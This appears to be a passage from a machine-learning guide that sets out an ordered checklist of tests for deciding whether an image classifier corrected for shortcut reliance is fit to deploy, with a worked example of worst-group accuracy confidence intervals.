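Before correcting the model, the team should write down the lowest worst-group accuracy it would accept and the largest drop in performance it would tolerate elsewhere. It can then run the following tests in order, and should not deploy the model if it fails any of them.

| Test | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| 1. Count the test images in every group | A group is too small for the precision needed, or the team has already used its images to choose settings |
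| 2. Measure accuracy on every group of the shifted test set | The lower end of the worst group's confidence interval is below the agreed level |
| 3. Run the edit-and-compare test with its control edit | Adding or removing the shortcut still changes clearly more predictions than the control does |
| 4. Measure foreground-only and shortcut-only accuracy, where the two can be separated | The model still does clearly better than guessing from the shortcut alone, or has become worse at classifying the object alone |
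| 5. Repeat tests 2 and 3 for every other suspected shortcut | The model relies on any of them more than it did before the correction |
| 6. Compare accuracy on each class and data source with the uncorrected model | Any of them has lost more than the agreed amount |
| 7. Repeat the correction with the same settings and new random seeds | Some of the resulting models fail an earlier test |
| 8. Search the corrected model's attribution maps again | The maps highlight a new irrelevant feature, and an edit test confirms that the model uses it |

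The first test comes before the others because they depend on it. Suppose the agreed level is 75% and the corrected model gets 50 of 62 images in the worst group right. Its accuracy is 81%, but the confidence interval runs from about 71% to 90%. The lower end is below 75%, so the model fails the second test. With 201 of 250 images right, the accuracy is slightly lower, but the interval runs from about 75.5% to 85.3%, so the model passes.

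The maps come last because a clean map can't make up for failing any other test. They are still worth searching because they may reveal a shortcut nobody thought to include in the fifth test.
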